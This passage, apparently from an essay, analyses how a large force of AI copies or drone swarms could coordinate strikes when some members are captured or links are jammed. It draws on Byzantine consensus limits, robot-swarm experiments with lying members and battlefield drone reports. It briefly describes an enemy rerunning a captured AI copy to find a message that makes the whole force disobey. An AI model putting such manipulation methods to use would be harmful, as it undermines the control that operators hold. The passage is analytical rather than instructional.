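AI copies could also be very numerous. Training a model takes far more computing power than running one copy, so the computers that trained it can later run a great many. In a 2025 interview with Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo, founder of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, described a scenario in which a few companies each run one to three of their best AIs in a million copies, and "basically 10 minds" decide almost everything.

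The economist Robin Hanson, replying to Shulman in *Shulman On Superorgs*, doubted that groups need to be so tightly bound to get most of the gains from coordination.

### What a common goal leaves out

These arguments are about motives, but the theorems already assume that loyal members want the same thing. The opposing view is based on what happens to messages and members in a war. The defence analyst Andrew Metrick said forces should assume that in places "our communications are going to break and fail" (Losey, 2023, *Military must train to fight when communications break down*). Machines can lose contact too, because an enemy can jam a ground robot's radio or cut its fibre-optic cable (Defense One, 2025).

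Shulman's methods could make agreement harder. A copy that returns to an earlier saved state forgets any promises it made under Paxos since that state was saved, so the operator would have to store them outside the copy. Willingness to take losses doesn't help with voting either. If 90 of a hundred copies are destroyed at once, the remaining ten can't form a majority of the original group, which the usual rules require even for approving replacements.

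### Thirty-three captured copies

Suppose a hundred copies must strike together or hold, and a strike succeeds only if all the loyal copies join in. They use a protocol such as HotStuff, in which every decision needs 67 signed approvals, and they hold until they reach a decision. An opponent captures some copies and jams some links.

The usual guarantees hold with 33 captured copies, but the opponent can still cause a delay or a wrong decision. If the captured copies stay silent, the 67 required approvals must come from all 67 loyal copies, so jamming one of them for an hour delays the decision by an hour.

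The copies can make a wrong decision because they can't safely wait for more than 67 reports about the enemy's defences. The other 33 may never arrive. The opponent can jam 33 loyal copies until the count is over, leaving 67 reports, 34 from loyal copies and 33 from captured ones. If 33 of the 34 loyal copies favour a strike and one favours holding, the captured copies can also report in favour of holding, which then wins by 34 to 33. All the loyal copies then hold, although nearly all of them may have seen a good opportunity to strike.

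If message delays had a known limit, the copies could wait for every loyal copy's report. Otherwise, they could give more weight to reports that several copies can check for themselves.

### Thirty-four captured copies

If one more copy is captured, agreement is no longer guaranteed and the force can split. A captured leader, helped by the other captured copies, can get half of the loyal copies to approve a strike and the other half to approve holding.

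A pause between the decision and the strike might prevent the disaster. If the two loyal groups can exchange their orders during the pause, they will find the same 34 signatures on both, which exposes every captured copy. Both groups can then hold off. But if the opponent keeps them apart until the pause ends, one group will strike alone.

The copies can also require more approvals. If 80 of the 100 copies must approve an order, any two sets of approvals share at least 60 copies, so even 59 captured copies can't get two conflicting orders approved. But 21 silent copies can then prevent any decision. This makes sense for a force that fears a divided strike more than a missed one, though it also helps an opponent who only wants to prevent the strike.

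### A network split into sixty and forty

Now suppose no copy has been captured, but jamming separates sixty copies from the other forty. Neither side can collect 67 approvals, so both hold. The split delays the copies, which have no guarantee of reaching a decision until it ends.

If the designers had planned only for crashes and broken links, 51 approvals would be enough. The sixty could then decide to strike while the forty remained undecided. This would break no rule of consensus, because no two copies would have decided differently. But if the sixty attacked at once, they would do so without the forty and lose. For a joint strike, the copies must therefore agree on a decision and all learn of it in time.

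The designers could prepare smaller operations that sixty or forty copies can carry out alone, against targets assigned in advance.

A sixty-forty disagreement is much less serious if the network is intact, because the copies can count all hundred votes and strike. However, 11 captured copies among the sixty would be enough to reverse the result.

### Delays with no known limit

If every message arrives but may take any length of time, the FLP theorem applies, and the copies are no longer guaranteed to reach a decision. Even if they do decide, the strike may fail. If they decide at 05:00 to strike at 06:00, some may not learn of the decision until 07:00, after the others have attacked without them. A later start gives the news more time to spread, but no start time is certain to be late enough. The copies can be sure of striking together only if they settled the plan before they separated.

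### Acting without a vote

Jamming can't stop copies from carrying out a fixed plan, such as attacking at 06:00 whatever happens. But every copy knows the plan, so the first one captured may reveal it to the enemy. The jammed copies also can't safely call off the attack.

Copies under a single commander don't need to vote. If the commander is loyal and its signed orders get through in time, the force acts together. But if an opponent captures 33 of the hundred copies at random, there is a 33 percent chance that the commander is one of them. An opponent who can identify the commander will try to capture it first.

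Independent local action is the hardest to disrupt. Each copy attacks when its own part of the wall looks weak and otherwise holds. A captured copy can't mislead the rest, because they don't rely on each other's messages. But the force loses the advantage of concentrating its attack, and the defenders may be able to defeat its units one at a time.

How much these limits matter depends on the conflict. Copies that do research, write software or run factories can mostly work separately and combine their results later, as the 10,000 agents working on the Navier–Stokes problem did. A force could gain much of its strength this way without holding a vote. A large force can also withstand many captures. A million copies could still reach agreement with 333,333 of them captured, and an opponent could hardly capture that many one by one. The greater dangers for such a force would be jammed links and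 a flaw that every copy shares.

### The comparison with human forces

A hundred human commanders with 34 traitors among them would face the same bound, and jamming would leave them just as unsure whether an order had arrived. The theorems alone therefore give neither side an advantage, though three practical differences could.

Copies can exchange messages faster than human officers can. In one test described earlier, a hundred machines typically reached agreement in about half a second. If jamming stopped for two seconds, such machines might complete a vote, while officers could barely begin a conversation. But if the jamming never stops, speed makes no difference. Copies would also lose most of this advantage if they had to think for a minute before each message.

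Software can check a hundred signatures almost instantly, which would make authentication easier for AI copies than for people. But copies couldn't verify each other by recognizing a voice or asking about a shared memory, as people can, because a captured copy has the same manner and many of the same memories as a loyal one. They would have to rely on their secret keys.

Shared flaws are probably a greater risk for AI copies than for human soldiers. An enemy who captures one copy and the computer that runs it might be able to run it thousands of times to find a message that makes it disobey. The same message might then work on the rest of the force. Human soldiers also share training and equipment, but an enemy can't rerun a prisoner's mind to learn what would fool the whole army.

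Shared hardware creates a similar risk. The British government said a radio-wave weapon used by the British Army hit several drones at once with almost instant effect (Ruitenberg, 2025, *In first, British Army uses radio-wave weapon to knock out drone swarm*). A force that plans for its members to fail one at a time may be badly unprepared for such a weapon.

### Robots that lie about the floor

Experiments with physical robots have shown that a group can sometimes work despite members that report false information. In *Robot swarms neutralize harmful Byzantine robots using a blockchain-based token economy*, Strobel, Pacheco and Dorigo (2023) had up to 24 small robots estimate how much of a floor was white. The correct answer was 25 percent, but some robots always reported zero.

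The robots kept a shared ledger and had to spend tokens to submit a report. Software on the ledger rejected reports that were too far from the group's current estimate. Robots with accepted reports got their tokens back, plus a share of the tokens spent on rejected reports. The liars gradually ran out of tokens and could no longer influence the estimate.

With nine liars among 24 robots, the median error stayed below 2.2 percentage points, while a plain average would have been about nine points too low. The group took longer to settle on an estimate when there were more liars. The method also worked when eight robots were spread so thinly that they usually had no connection to any other robot. Their network often split and rejoined, but this did little harm because no robot had to act at a particular moment.

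Nine out of 24 is more than a third, but this doesn't contradict the Byzantine bound, because the nine robots lied about the floor in a simple way and otherwise followed the rules of the ledger. Strobel and colleagues acknowledged that cleverer liars could get round their method, and that an attacker who controlled more than half the robots could make the ledger untrustworthy.

In later work, the same group confirmed the first concern. *Self-governed access control in open robot swarms using a blockchain-based DAO* (Zakir, Pacheco and colleagues, 2026) tested liars that reported a value nine points below the group's average, just inside the rejection threshold of ten points. The liars gradually pulled the estimate towards zero without being rejected. To fix this, the researchers let each robot submit a list of suspects, identified by its own method, and removed any robot that appeared on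 at least half of the submitted lists.

Voting out liars worked much better when newcomers had to wait before voting. In one simulated test, liars kept joining a group of 12 honest robots. When newcomers needed ten accepted reports before they could vote, liars made up as much as 80 percent of the group at one point, but their share later fell below a third. When newcomers needed only one, liars voted out honest robots and took over. The loss of honest robots could then stall the ledger, leaving the group unable to remove anyone else. A force of AI copies that brings in replacements during a battle could face a similar problem.

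Zakir and colleagues relied mainly on simulations, with a few demonstrations on real robots, and said research on securing robot swarms is still at an early stage.

### Drone swarms under jamming

Accounts differ on how far armies have got with drone swarms. DroneXL (2025), relaying a Wall Street Journal report, described Ukraine's use of software from Swarmer, a local company, as the first documented routine use of swarms in combat. *The UK's Defence Investment Plan Has a Lethal Drone Swarm Vision*, a 2026 commentary from the British defence institute RUSI, said that swarms had not yet appeared in Ukraine "on any meaningful scale".

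Part of the disagreement is about definitions. RUSI distinguishes drones that react to new situations as a group from the more common case of one operator controlling many drones. The groups are also often small. According to The Decoder, Swarmer's missions typically used three to eight drones, although the company had tested 25.

Swarmer's chief executive, Serhii Kupriienko, gave much larger figures in interviews, including one in *Drone warfare in Ukraine* (Kryzhanivska, 2026). He said one swarm can include up to 690 drones, and the company's technology has reportedly flown more than 100,000 missions. The mission count doesn't show how many drones cooperated or how often their links failed. Kupriienko also said that cooperative autonomy was not yet widespread.

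Kupriienko defines a swarm as a group in which every drone knows everything about all the others and can make decisions without a leader. Jamming makes that shared knowledge impossible to guarantee, because a drone that is cut off can't know what the others have just done. Kupriienko accepts that the system must handle lost communication. For example, if one drone is lost, others take over its task. They can't always tell whether a silent drone has crashed or is only jammed, so two drones may attack the same target. This wastes a drone but is usually better than leaving the target alone.

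Designers can also give messages more routes. The Decoder reports that direct links between drones make jamming less effective. In RBC-Ukraine's *Expert reveals Russia's new 'smart' drone swarm tactics in attacks* (2026), a Ukrainian military expert describes Russian drones that use a mesh network to change course during an attack. In a mesh, drones can pass on one another's messages, so jamming one link doesn't necessarily cut a drone off. If the links fail, each drone can follow a simple rule on its own. RUSI suggests that drones could change course or return to their operator when jammed.

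Some research designs assume that these problems won't occur. *SwarmRaft* (Dev, Madhwal and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way for drones to agree on their positions when an enemy sends false satellite-navigation signals. A leader compares each drone's reported position with its measured distances from the others, and corrects any that don't fit. The design is meant to work if fewer than half the navigation receivers are wrong. But it assumes that every drone can reach every other on time and that no drone's computer or radio is compromised, so it doesn't cover jamming or capture.

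The evidence on lying members comes mainly from laboratory robots and simulations, while evidence on jamming comes mainly from wartime reports and companies' own accounts. Neither body of evidence is a good test of how a large force would handle both at once. Better tests are hard to arrange. Albon (2025), in *Pentagon unit seeks Ukraine-like conditions for drone testing*, reported that most commercial firms lack access to sites where they can test their drones under the conditions they might face in the field.
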